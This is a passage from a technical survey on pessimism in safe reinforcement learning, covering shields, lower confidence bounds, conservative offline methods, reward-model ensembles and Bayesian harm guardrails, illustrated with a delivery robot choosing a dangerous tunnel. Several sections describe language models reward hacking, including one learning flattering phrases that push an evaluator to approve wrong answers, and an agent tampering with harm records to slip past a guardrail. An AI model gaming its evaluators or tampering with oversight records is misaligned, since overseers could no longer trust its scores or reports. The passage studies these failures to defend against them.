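*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with unknown probabilities by replacing each estimate with an interval and assuming the worst value inside it. Guardrails that judge an action by the most cautious plausible theory of its harm apply a related idea. For one route with no accidents in n test trips, the upper end of the 95% interval that the paper uses is

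1 − 0.025^(1/n)

After three accident-free tunnel trips, the upper end is still 71%, so the shield blocks the tunnel. The robot would need 72 accident-free trips to bring the upper end below 5%, and its chance of managing that in the tunnel is about one in ten million. The road really is safe enough, but the robot has only about an even chance of completing 72 trips there without an accident. If it has one, the engineer has to collect more data before the robot can use the road.

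*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that every policy its shield permits meets the required level of safety if all the intervals contain the true probabilities. In the experiments, the overall confidence in the intervals was 95%. Under some technical conditions, the shield comes closer to permitting every safe policy as the number of samples grows. Sampling alone can't prove that a transition never happens, so the method also requires knowing either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have.

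The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on point estimates often earned high rewards with small and moderate samples but frequently missed the safety threshold. The robust shields met the threshold but earned lower rewards when samples were few. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples were not enough to build a robust shield. The main evidence for the method's safety is the proof, because each safety figure comes from only 15 evaluation episodes, which is too few to detect rare violations. A policy that broke the rule in one episode out of ten would have a 21% chance of completing all 15 without a violation.

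This shield also keeps a running budget for the probability of breaking the rule, instead of applying a simple threshold to each action. It permits any random mix of actions whose worst-case risk fits the budget. With accurate estimates and a budget of 5%, the robot could again take the tunnel on 21% of trips. The budget prevents risk from building up unnoticed and allows more reward. But the tunnel's reward matters again, because it determines how the robot uses its budget.

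#### Learning the model while acting

Brorholt and colleagues know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. They have no samples in advance, so they recalculate the shield every 1,000 episodes from the agent's own experience. With little data, a pessimistic shield rejects almost every action, whether dangerous or merely unfamiliar. If the agent always obeyed the shield, it might never collect the data that would show an action to be safe, so on 5% of steps it ignores the shield and takes a random action. This helps it find better routes in some environments, but it also means the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

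Pessimism didn't always make the final policy safer either. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the standard adaptive shield ended with 8.3% of episodes unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early. That route looks safer than unexplored alternatives only because the agent knows it better, so the shield keeps the agent on it.

Repeatedly updating a shield also complicates statistical guarantees. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use data to estimate a set of states from which an agent can stay safe with high probability for a given number of steps. Their basic guarantee applies to a set chosen in advance. If an algorithm uses the same data to search for a set and keep updating the shield, they say the guarantee no longer follows without further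 certification.

#### Shields that need no model

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, dispense with a model of the environment. A neural network, the cost critic, learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. The agent carries a risk budget x₀, and if its planned mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the plan fits. The expected total cost is then at most

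x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error in any state and γ is the discount factor for cost. With γ at 0.99, an error of just 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. That is twice the cost limit of 10 in most of the paper's experiments. The bound depends on the largest error and not the average one, which is appropriate, since a reward-seeking agent may go wherever the critic is most wrong.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training in two running tasks, and after a few steps in two Circle tasks. In the two Goal tasks, where the limit was 5, its average cost stayed below the limit, but individual runs varied more. It got less reward in those tasks than CPO and FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit. A version of the allowance method from Sootla and colleagues was safe in both Goal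 tasks but got almost no reward. The proof that shielded policies can achieve the best reward applies only to environments with no randomness.

#### Shields for changing conditions

A robot's operating conditions can also change in ways it can't observe directly, such as a slippery floor or a heavier load. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, infer such changes from the robot's recent movements. The shield predicts the next state for several candidate actions and subtracts a safety margin based on the size of recent prediction errors. The target is for the true error to exceed the estimate used in the margin on only 2% of steps.

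The paper bounds the share of steps with a violation by δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where δ is that 2% and ε̄ reflects how often the shield has no safe action to choose. If a safe action is always available, the bound is 2%, or 20 violations in 1,000 steps. If ε̄ is 10%, the bound rises to 11.8%. When the shield finds safe candidates, it picks at random among those with the largest safety margins and ignores their rewards. A high reward should therefore have less influence over which of the shield's errors the robot encounters.

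Kwon and colleagues varied gravity, friction, mass and other parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 during training, then tested the robots on values outside that range and with more obstacles. The full method combines the shield with a training term that discourages costly actions. It balanced reward and safety better than six rival methods, even though the rivals received the true parameters. The shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, and the method took 5% to 45% longer per episode than its base algorithm.

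### Removing the shield

The theorem about perfect filters requires the same filter at deployment as in training. For example, if the shield always replaces the tunnel with the road, proposing either one earns 6, so a robot that proposes the tunnel on every trip is optimal behind the shield and never has an accident in the tunnel. Without the shield, it drives into the tunnel every time. With masking, the problem is instead that the robot never tries the tunnel, so its estimate for the tunnel stays at the starting value, or at whatever a neural network infers from other routes.

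One remedy is to penalise each attempt at a blocked action. Even a small penalty would make proposing the tunnel less rewarding than proposing the road. But a robot that keeps learning after the shield is removed may try the tunnel and find that it gives a reward of 10.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents rely too much on a shield if it disappears suddenly. It proposes fading the shield out by applying it with a probability that declines over time. The agent then sometimes carries out an action that the shield would have blocked, and learns from the negative reward. This works only if the reward is actually negative. If accidents don't affect the robot's reward, the robot learns as the shield fades that the tunnel gives a reward of 10. If each accident carries a fixed penalty, a high enough tunnel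 reward still outweighs it.

A policy that is safe without a shield may become unsafe when conditions change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) tested a policy for balancing a pole on a cart. In the original task, the policy was perfectly safe without a shield and earned more reward than with one. When the task lasted longer, the unshielded policy still earned a good reward, but its probability of staying safe fell to almost zero, while the shielded policy's remained at 100%.

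## Pessimism about estimated reward

An agent that is pessimistic about reward ranks each option by a low estimate of its reward instead of the average, so an option with little evidence behind it has to look very good before the agent takes it. This method requires only the agent's own records, whereas a shield can't block anything without some knowledge of the danger.

### The lower confidence bound

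The usual low estimate is the lower confidence bound, or LCB:

LCB(a) = r̂(a) − k × σ/√n(a)

Here r̂(a) is the average recorded reward for action a, n(a) is the number of times a appears in the record, and σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. σ/√n(a) is the standard error of the average. The designer chooses k, the pessimism coefficient.

Suppose single rewards have a standard deviation of 4, and the delivery robot's log contains 100 road trips with an average reward of 6 and four tunnel trips with an average of 10. The standard errors are 0.4 and 2. The robot prefers the road if

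6 − 0.4k > 10 − 2k, so k > 2.5

With k at 3, the road's bound is 4.8 and the tunnel's is 4, so the robot takes the road. If the four tunnel trips had averaged 100, k would have to exceed 94/1.6, or about 59, for the robot to make the same choice. More tunnel trips would also raise the k required.

| Tunnel trips in the log | k needed at tunnel reward 10 | k needed at tunnel reward 100 |
|---|---|---|
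| 4 | 2.5 | 59 |
| 25 | 10 | 235 |
| 64 | 40 | 940 |
| 100 | none is enough | none is enough |

After 100 tunnel trips, both routes have a standard error of 0.4, so the penalties cancel for any value of k. About 20 of those trips ended in an accident, but the reward does not reflect accidents, so each one counts only as another observation of a high reward.

A coefficient of 59 would also be hard to justify statistically. If the tunnel's true reward were 6, four trips would practically never average 100, so the true reward is almost certainly high. A coefficient of 2.5 makes sense when the high estimate is due to chance. If the tunnel's true reward is 5 and the road's estimate of 6 is exact, the robot has a 31% chance of choosing the tunnel after four trips without pessimism, and a 0.6% chance with a coefficient of 2.5.

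The lower confidence bound therefore guards against overestimated rewards but not against harm that the reward omits. It also doesn't help when reward and harm are both known, because the uncertainty is then zero.

Pessimism can even lead an agent to choose the dangerous route. If a reckless operator recorded 100 tunnel trips with an average reward of 5 and four road trips with an average reward of 6, an agent without pessimism would take the road. With k above 0.625, the agent takes the tunnel, despite its greater danger and lower average reward, because the log contains many more tunnel trips.

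### What the offline guarantees promise

The optimiser's curse is especially damaging offline, because the agent can't correct an overestimate by trying the option. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) trace the problem to using the same data to choose a policy and to estimate its value.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the record contains one trial of each of ten inferior actions, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them has an average reward of 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will then pick an inferior one, even if the record contains hundreds of trials of the best action.

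Their remedy is a lower confidence bound that needs no standard deviation. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is

b(a) = √(log(2A/δ) / (2n(a)))

where A is the number of actions and δ (delta) is a small permitted probability of error. An action that the record doesn't contain gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1.

For other rewards, the penalty grows with the range of rewards that the designer considers possible. With three routes, δ at 0.05 and rewards of up to 200, the penalty is about 155 for a route with four trips and 31 for one with 100. A tunnel that averaged 100 over four trips then has a bound of −55, against −25 for the road, so the robot stays on the road. After seven tunnel trips at the same average, it would choose the tunnel.

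The guarantee is that, with high probability, the chosen action earns almost as much reward as any action that the data cover well. The possible loss shrinks in proportion to √(C/N), where N is the number of records and C is one divided by the well-covered action's share of the data. A robot that always takes the tunnel satisfies this guarantee, because it earns more there than on the road.

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to problems with many steps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, contrasts it with online learning, where agents often add a bonus for uncertainty so that they will explore. The pessimistic version subtracts a penalty at every step h:

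Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ (gamma) must be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, with high probability. Jin and colleagues prove that the agent's expected return then falls short of the best possible return by at most

2 × the sum over steps of the expected Γ along the best policy's path

The data needs to cover only the best policy and can be sparse elsewhere. However, it must come from the MDP the agent is trying to solve, with its true reward function. If the recorded reward leaves out accidents, the theorem still holds, but the "best" policy is the one that earns the most recorded reward.

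For the robot, the best policy in this sense is to take the tunnel every time. Suppose Γ is three standard errors and the error bounds hold. After 100 tunnel trips, Γ is 1.2 for the tunnel, so the robot can lose at most 2.4 compared with always taking the tunnel. Taking the road would lose 4, so the theorem guarantees that the robot takes the tunnel. The same guarantee holds for any log with more than 36 tunnel trips.

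### Conservative Q-Learning

A lower confidence bound is easy to compute when the agent can count how often it has tried each action. With camera images or continuous movements, hardly any situation occurs twice. Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't require counts. Rashidinejad and colleagues list it among methods that reduce the Q-values of actions missing from the data.

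It does this by adding a term to the error that training minimises:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions]

The sum runs over all actions, and the highest Q-values dominate its logarithm. Training therefore lowers the Q-values of whichever actions look best and raises those of the actions in the data. If the best-looking action is also the usual one in the data, the two effects nearly cancel. An action that looks good but rarely occurs in the data has its Q-value lowered the most. The setting α (alpha) controls how strong these effects are.

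In a problem with one state, and with half the squared error as the ordinary training error, the result is

Q(a) = r̂(a) − α × (p(a)/d(a) − 1)

where d(a) is the action's share of the data and p(a) is the share it would get from Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1, using the new Q-values. For a log with 100 road trips and four tunnel trips, setting α to 1 lowers the tunnel's estimate from 10 to 5.0 and raises the road's from 6 to 6.2. The robot takes the road.

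This method has the same limitation as the lower confidence bound. To keep the robot on the road, α has to exceed 0.32 when the tunnel reward is 10 and 7.5 when it is 100. If the log contains equally many trips on each route, no value of α makes the road score higher than the tunnel.

### When the best-paid records are the most harmful

Suppose the log does record accidents. An offline agent can then look for a policy that respects a cost limit, but in many datasets the episodes with the highest reward also have the highest cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a property they call ε-reducibility. A trajectory is the complete record of one episode. For a dataset T and a cost limit κ, let

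- PF be the highest reward of any trajectory in T with a cost of at most κ
- IPF be the highest reward of any trajectory in T with a cost of at least κ

The dataset is ε-reducible if PF = IPF + ε. If ε is positive, the highest-reward trajectory is safe, so an agent that simply pursues reward may also end up safe. If ε is negative, the highest-reward trajectory breaks the limit. Temptation, as defined earlier, is a property of policies and their expected returns, whereas ε-reducibility depends on which trajectories the dataset contains.

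If the robot's log consists of ten-trip shifts and the limit is one accident per shift, the best safe shift might earn 60 and the best unsafe one 100. Then ε is −40, or −940 if the tunnel reward is 100. But ε also depends on luck. A robot that spends a whole shift in the tunnel has a 38% chance of having at most one accident. If the log contains one such shift, the best safe shift earns 100 and ε rises to zero, although the tunnel is as dangerous as before. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can fail in highly random environments and advise against comparing its values across tasks.

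To test whether a negative ε makes learning harder, they removed the unsafe trajectories with the highest rewards from datasets for two running tasks. This raised ε, as a fraction of the highest reward in the dataset, from −0.040 to 0.189 for the ant and from −0.281 to 0.102 for the drone. They then trained three offline methods that ignore cost. The table gives average cost as a multiple of the limit.

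| Method | Ant, full data | Ant, reduced data | Drone, full data | Drone, reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 2.47 | 0.91 | 4.69 | 1.03 |
| BCQ | 5.39 | 1.19 | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| BEAR | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Five of the six agents broke the limit on the full data, but only two did on the reduced data, by 3% and 19%. BCQ and BEAR both keep the agent's actions close to recorded ones, which gives little protection when the recorded data contain high-reward dangerous behaviour. The experiment compares only two datasets per task, so it is better evidence that positive and negative ε differ than that every reduction in ε makes a problem harder.

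### Asking for more reward than is safe

Liu and colleagues propose a sequence model that learns to predict the next action from the recent past, the reward still wanted and the cost still allowed. After training, an operator can ask, for example, for a reward of 80 and a cost of at most 10. Some requests are impossible because no recorded behaviour earns that much reward at that cost, and the model must then either fall short of the reward or exceed the cost limit.

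To train the agent to sacrifice reward, Liu and colleagues added artificial examples to the data. They took requests for more reward than the cost limit allowed and labelled the highest-reward trajectory within that limit as the correct response. When they asked the trained agent for more and more reward, its reward levelled off and its cost stayed within the limit. Without the artificial examples, the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit. This directly tests whether the agent stays cautious as the operator asks for more reward, but the rewards in the task itself stayed the same.

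The full method stayed within the limit on all five running and Circle tasks, with an average reward of 83 on a scale from 0 to 100. The only other method that stayed within the limit on all five was behaviour cloning (copying recorded actions) on the safe trajectories alone, and it earned 71. Two methods with learned multipliers averaged 2.67 and 1.2 times the limit.

Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for the poor results with multipliers. If every reward estimate is too high by the same amount, the best policy still looks best. But the agent must compare a cost estimate with a fixed limit, so even a small uniform error can make it unsafe or needlessly cautious. An agent learning offline has no chance to discover that error.

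### Newer methods for tempting datasets

Several recent methods change the training data before the agent learns from it. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes every trajectory above the cost limit and relabels the rest as examples of how to act under that limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the unsafe trajectories but gives them less weight the further they exceed the limit. It also applies a cost penalty that adapts during training.

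In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model generates plans that respect a cost limit, and a separate reward predictor steers them towards higher reward. If high reward and high cost occur together in the data, the predictor learns to favour features that go with both. Steering towards reward then also raises cost, which is the gradient conflict described earlier. To counter this, the method lowers the recorded reward of trajectories that incur cost in the part of the plan that the agent is about to carry out. This makes the predictor less likely to assign high reward to harmful behaviour.

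In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), agents that copied only the truly safe trajectories met the cost limit on eight of nine tasks. Reweighting individual steps often made agents less safe. Avoiding a hazard can take a series of coordinated movements, and reweighting single steps can break up the series. On one navigation task, however, five of eleven step-reweighting variants met the limit and earned more reward than copying did, but with much thinner safety margins. On two harder tasks, none of nine variants met the limit.

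Selecting by outcome works less well when harm happens by chance. Suppose a log contains 50 ten-trip shifts on the road and 50 in the tunnel, and an engineer keeps only the shifts without accidents. About 45 road shifts and five tunnel shifts remain. A robot that copies the remaining shifts has an accident on about 3% of trips, compared with 10.5% in the original log. A robot that looks for the highest reward in them takes the tunnel on every trip, because the remaining tunnel shifts show a reward of 100 and no harm.

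All these methods need a cost label on each trajectory. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts from records with neither reward nor cost labels. It assumes a large set of successful trajectories that vary in how harmful they are, and a small set of successful ones that people have identified as harmful, such as drives through red lights. A cost model learns to score the harmful set higher than the mixed one. The agent then imitates the mixed set while keeping the learned cost within a limit. *OSIL* reports that this method outperformed the best rival on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8. Because people supply examples of harm, the method helps with harm that the reward omits, but only as far as the cost model generalises from those examples.

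### Penalising uncertain reward models

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how good an answer is. A simple way to use one is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest predicted score. As N grows, the highest score rises, but more of it may come from the reward model's errors. Choosing answers that exploit such errors is a form of reward hacking.

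In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply a lower confidence bound to this problem. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they use the prediction error as a measure of uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from the score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 answers per problem. The table shows percent accuracy at the best number of answers (N) and at 512.

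| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented about 80% of the loss in accuracy on GSM8K, the only kind of problem the small network had trained on, and about half of the loss on BigBench-Hard, which was furthest from its training. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better. Mild pessimism did little in a separate GSM8K test, where the penalty's weight ranged from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone). A weight of 0.2 raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.2% to only 72.5%, while a weight of 0.6 raised it to 80.2%.

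Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores are related. One can take their average, their minimum, or the average minus a multiple of their variance. All three follow from

r̃ = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

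where r is one model's score and β (beta) controls the pessimism. A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, r̃ is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose five models estimate the tunnel's reward and all agree that the road's is 6.

| Estimates for the tunnel | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.25 × variance |
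|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 120, 120, 120, 120, 2 | 96 | 2 | −600 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

One low estimate is enough for the minimum to keep the robot out of the tunnel, however high the other four get. The variance penalty also keeps the robot out, but it is too pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues point out that the penalized estimate can fall below the lowest of the five, which no weighting of them could justify. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%. When all five models agree, none of the three rules keeps the robot out of the tunnel.

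Caution at one stage of training may not carry over to the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model offline, holding each to its original behaviour with a different strength, then trained each version further against an average of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking was 31 for the version held most weakly, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the one held most strongly. With only three settings, the measure would rise in this order by chance one time in six. They attribute the effect to a loss of variety in the model's answers, but the variety they measured was nearly the same in all three versions. The result is weak evidence that caution in the first stage causes harm, but it is a reason to test the second stage separately.

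### Errors that all reward models share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the error in their average score is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as J grows. Otherwise, it never falls below ρσ². In one test, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation no number of models would be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones.

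Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the error they share. The expected disagreement is σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J, which falls as the correlation rises. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't identify a shared error. Suppose five models all give the tunnel a 10. Its true value could be 10, or it could be 5, with every model scoring it 5 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no rule for combining them can distinguish the two. Models that learned from the same delivery records, with the accidents missing, would share this kind of error.

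*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging reward models often still helps. It proves that gains from training on a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough on the original model's answers. Averaging reward models from separate training runs brings the learned reward closer to the true one by cancelling errors that differ between runs, though it can't cancel errors that every run repeats.

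In an experiment on GSM8K, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers per problem and compared every combination of five reward models. On 120 test problems, the full panel overstated the quality of its chosen answers by less than single models did (a difference of 0.107 on a common scale), but the share of correct choices rose by only 2.8 percentage points. Choosing by the panel's average score gave a correct answer for 10% of problems, although one was available for about 37%. Using the minimum score or subtracting an uncertainty penalty gave 10.8%, too small a difference to show that either rule beats the plain average.

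Longer optimisation can make a shared error dominate. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on GSM8K, using as its only reward the probability that an evaluator model would answer "yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When they trained far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made the evaluator more likely to answer "yes".

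They then took the plain average of judgements from four evaluators, three of them from other model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly. Using the minimum instead might have delayed the collapse if one evaluator had kept giving that reasoning low scores.

Outside evidence worked better than more judgments. In one version of their experiment, Rentschler and Roberts had the model evaluate its own answers and included the true answer in some of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the true answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

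## Pessimism about unknown harm

Pessimism about estimated reward stops protecting the robot once its log contains enough tunnel trips. An agent can instead be pessimistic about what kind of world it is in, and allow that a route may lead to disaster even if no recorded trip there has gone wrong.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out this idea for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. They start from the premise that nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so designers can't forbid them all, as a shield with a known model does.

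### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a collection of world models. Each is a complete hypothesis about the environment and gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history of actions. The agent assigns each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, which favours models that predicted what happened. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

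At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models from most to least probable.
2. It keeps models from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds β (beta), a number between 0 and 1.
3. For every policy, it finds the lowest expected return under any model it has kept.
4. It chooses the policy for which this lowest return is highest.

In symbols, the agent maximises over policies π the quantity

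min V_ν(π), taken over all kept models ν

where V_ν(π) is the expected return of π if model ν (nu) is true. A larger β keeps more models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

An agent like this avoids experiments, so it needs another source of information. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a person or a known-safe policy that can choose an action on its behalf. Before acting, the agent samples from its beliefs one world model and one hypothesis about the mentor's policy. It calculates the return X that this mentor would get in this world and compares it with Y, the worst-case return of its own best policy. It defers to the mentor if Y is zero or if X exceeds Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, an agent with X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2 defers 30% of the time.

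### Three models of the tunnel

To isolate the effect of β, this example has no mentor, and an accident cancels the trip's reward. The robot knows that the footpath is worth 4 per trip and the road 5.94, but it has three models of the tunnel.

| Model of the tunnel | Belief | Value at tunnel reward 10 | Value at tunnel reward 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accidents | 0.90 | 10 | 100 |
| Accidents on 20% of trips | 0.07 | 8 | 80 |
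| Certain collapse | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.95, the robot keeps the first two models, since its beliefs in them add up to 0.97. The tunnel's worst-case value is 8, so the robot takes it. With β at 0.98, the robot keeps all three models. The tunnel's worst-case value drops to 0, so the robot takes the road. It would still take the road if the tunnel's reward were 100 or a million, because a collapse cancels any reward.

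The size of the reward therefore no longer matters, but the probability of the disaster does. For any β below 0.97, the robot ignores the collapse. The ranking depends only on each model's probability, so the robot treats a collapse that would kill a hundred people the same as an equally probable one that would only scratch the robot.

New evidence can also remove the protection. Suppose the true accident rate is 20% and β is 0.95. The robot's first tunnel trip has an 80% chance of going well. If it does, the robot rules out the possibility that collapse is certain. The tunnel's worst-case value then stays at 8 or more, so the robot keeps using it and has about 200 accidents in 1,000 trips. The robot switches to the road only if the first trip ends in an accident. With β at 0.98, the robot never enters the tunnel, so it gets no evidence about its safety.

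Once the robot knows that the accident rate is 20%, pessimism no longer affects its choice. The tunnel's expected value is 80% of its reward, which is more than the road's value whenever that reward is above 7.4, so the robot again needs a cost limit or a penalty.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

They show that, in the limit of a long life, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero. Both results hold with probability one if the true environment is among the agent's world models, the mentor's true policy is among its hypotheses about the mentor, and the actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The sets of models and hypotheses can be infinite, but they must be countable, and every member must have a non-zero prior.

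The agent can also do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

There is no bound on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that such bounds on lost reward are impossible in general environments because these can contain traps that an agent cannot leave.

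The third result concerns safety, and they call it "probably respecting precedent". Take any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

Here μ (mu) is the true environment, and μ_E is a model that matches it exactly until E happens, after which all reward stops forever. w(μ_E) is the prior probability of that model. The proof has four steps:

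- Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other.
- The posterior probability of the truth is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. The chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its prior, for instance, is at most 1%.
- If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore probably always keeps μ_E.
- Any policy that causes E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.

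This argument doesn't use the true reward for causing E. Even if the tunnel gives a reward of a million and nobody records the accidents, there is still a model in which entering the tunnel ends all reward. Pessimism about the world can therefore protect against a harm that the reward omits, which a lower confidence bound cannot do. The designers don't have to describe the harm, but they need a collection of models rich enough to contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter use all models that a program can run within given limits on time and memory, and the theorem covers events that a program can detect within slightly tighter limits.

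The drawback is that β must be extremely close to 1. A 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999 if μ_E has a prior of one in a thousand, and within a hundred-billionth of 1 if the prior is one in a billion. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first. Evidence from that period would raise the probability of the true environment, and with it the probability of μ_E.

The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event, so the mentor's actions matter. Suppose the mentor drives through the tunnel once without an accident, which has an 80% chance at the true accident rate. This shows that collapse isn't certain, so even the robot with β at 0.98 then gives the tunnel a worst-case value of 8 and starts using it.

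### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a component that checks another agent's proposed actions. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm and rejects an action if the estimate exceeds a threshold, regardless of the size of the reward.

Every theory of the world gives its own probability of harm for a proposed action. Nobody knows which theory is true, so Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is both plausible and cautious. Their first bound is for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It picks the theory τ̃ (tau) with the highest product of posterior probability P and harm probability h. After some finite number of observations, the true theory τ* has the highest posterior, and then

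P(τ*) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) h(τ*)

Dividing by P(τ*) shows that the true probability of harm is no higher than h(τ̃). The result doesn't say how many observations this takes.

The second bound allows for data that aren't independent, since an agent's own actions affect what it observes. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm stays at or below this estimate at every step.

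For the robot's three models and a rejection threshold of 5%, the estimates differ widely.

| Method | Estimated chance of an accident in the tunnel | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all three models | 4.4% | Allow |
| First bound | 100% | Reject |
| Second bound, α = 0.1 | 0% | Allow |
| Second bound, α = 0.05 | 20% | Reject |
| Second bound, α = 0.02 | 100% | Reject |

If the 20% model is true and its prior is 0.07, a 90% guarantee requires α to be below 0.007. With α that low, the second bound would put the probability that the tunnel collapses at 1.

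A guardrail that learns from recorded harm has another weakness, because an agent could tamper with the records. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can then reject an agent's first attempt at it.

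### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a problem in which high reward and danger coincide. The agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has a visible list of ten random binary digits, and there is one hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and updates its beliefs after every reward.

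The bandit explodes, ending the episode, if a reward exceeds a threshold E. E is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm. An arm whose average equals E explodes half the time, while an arm with an average 2 points lower explodes on about 2% of pulls. The agent uses Boltzmann exploration, so it favours arms with high expected reward and ignores the risk of explosion. The guardrail removes any arm whose estimated chance of exploding exceeds a threshold C, and the episode ends if no arm is left.

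They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of C. One "cheats" by using the true hidden list. The table shows the average number of deaths (explosions) and the average reward per episode.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability ("cheating") | Near zero at low C, high at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average over beliefs |
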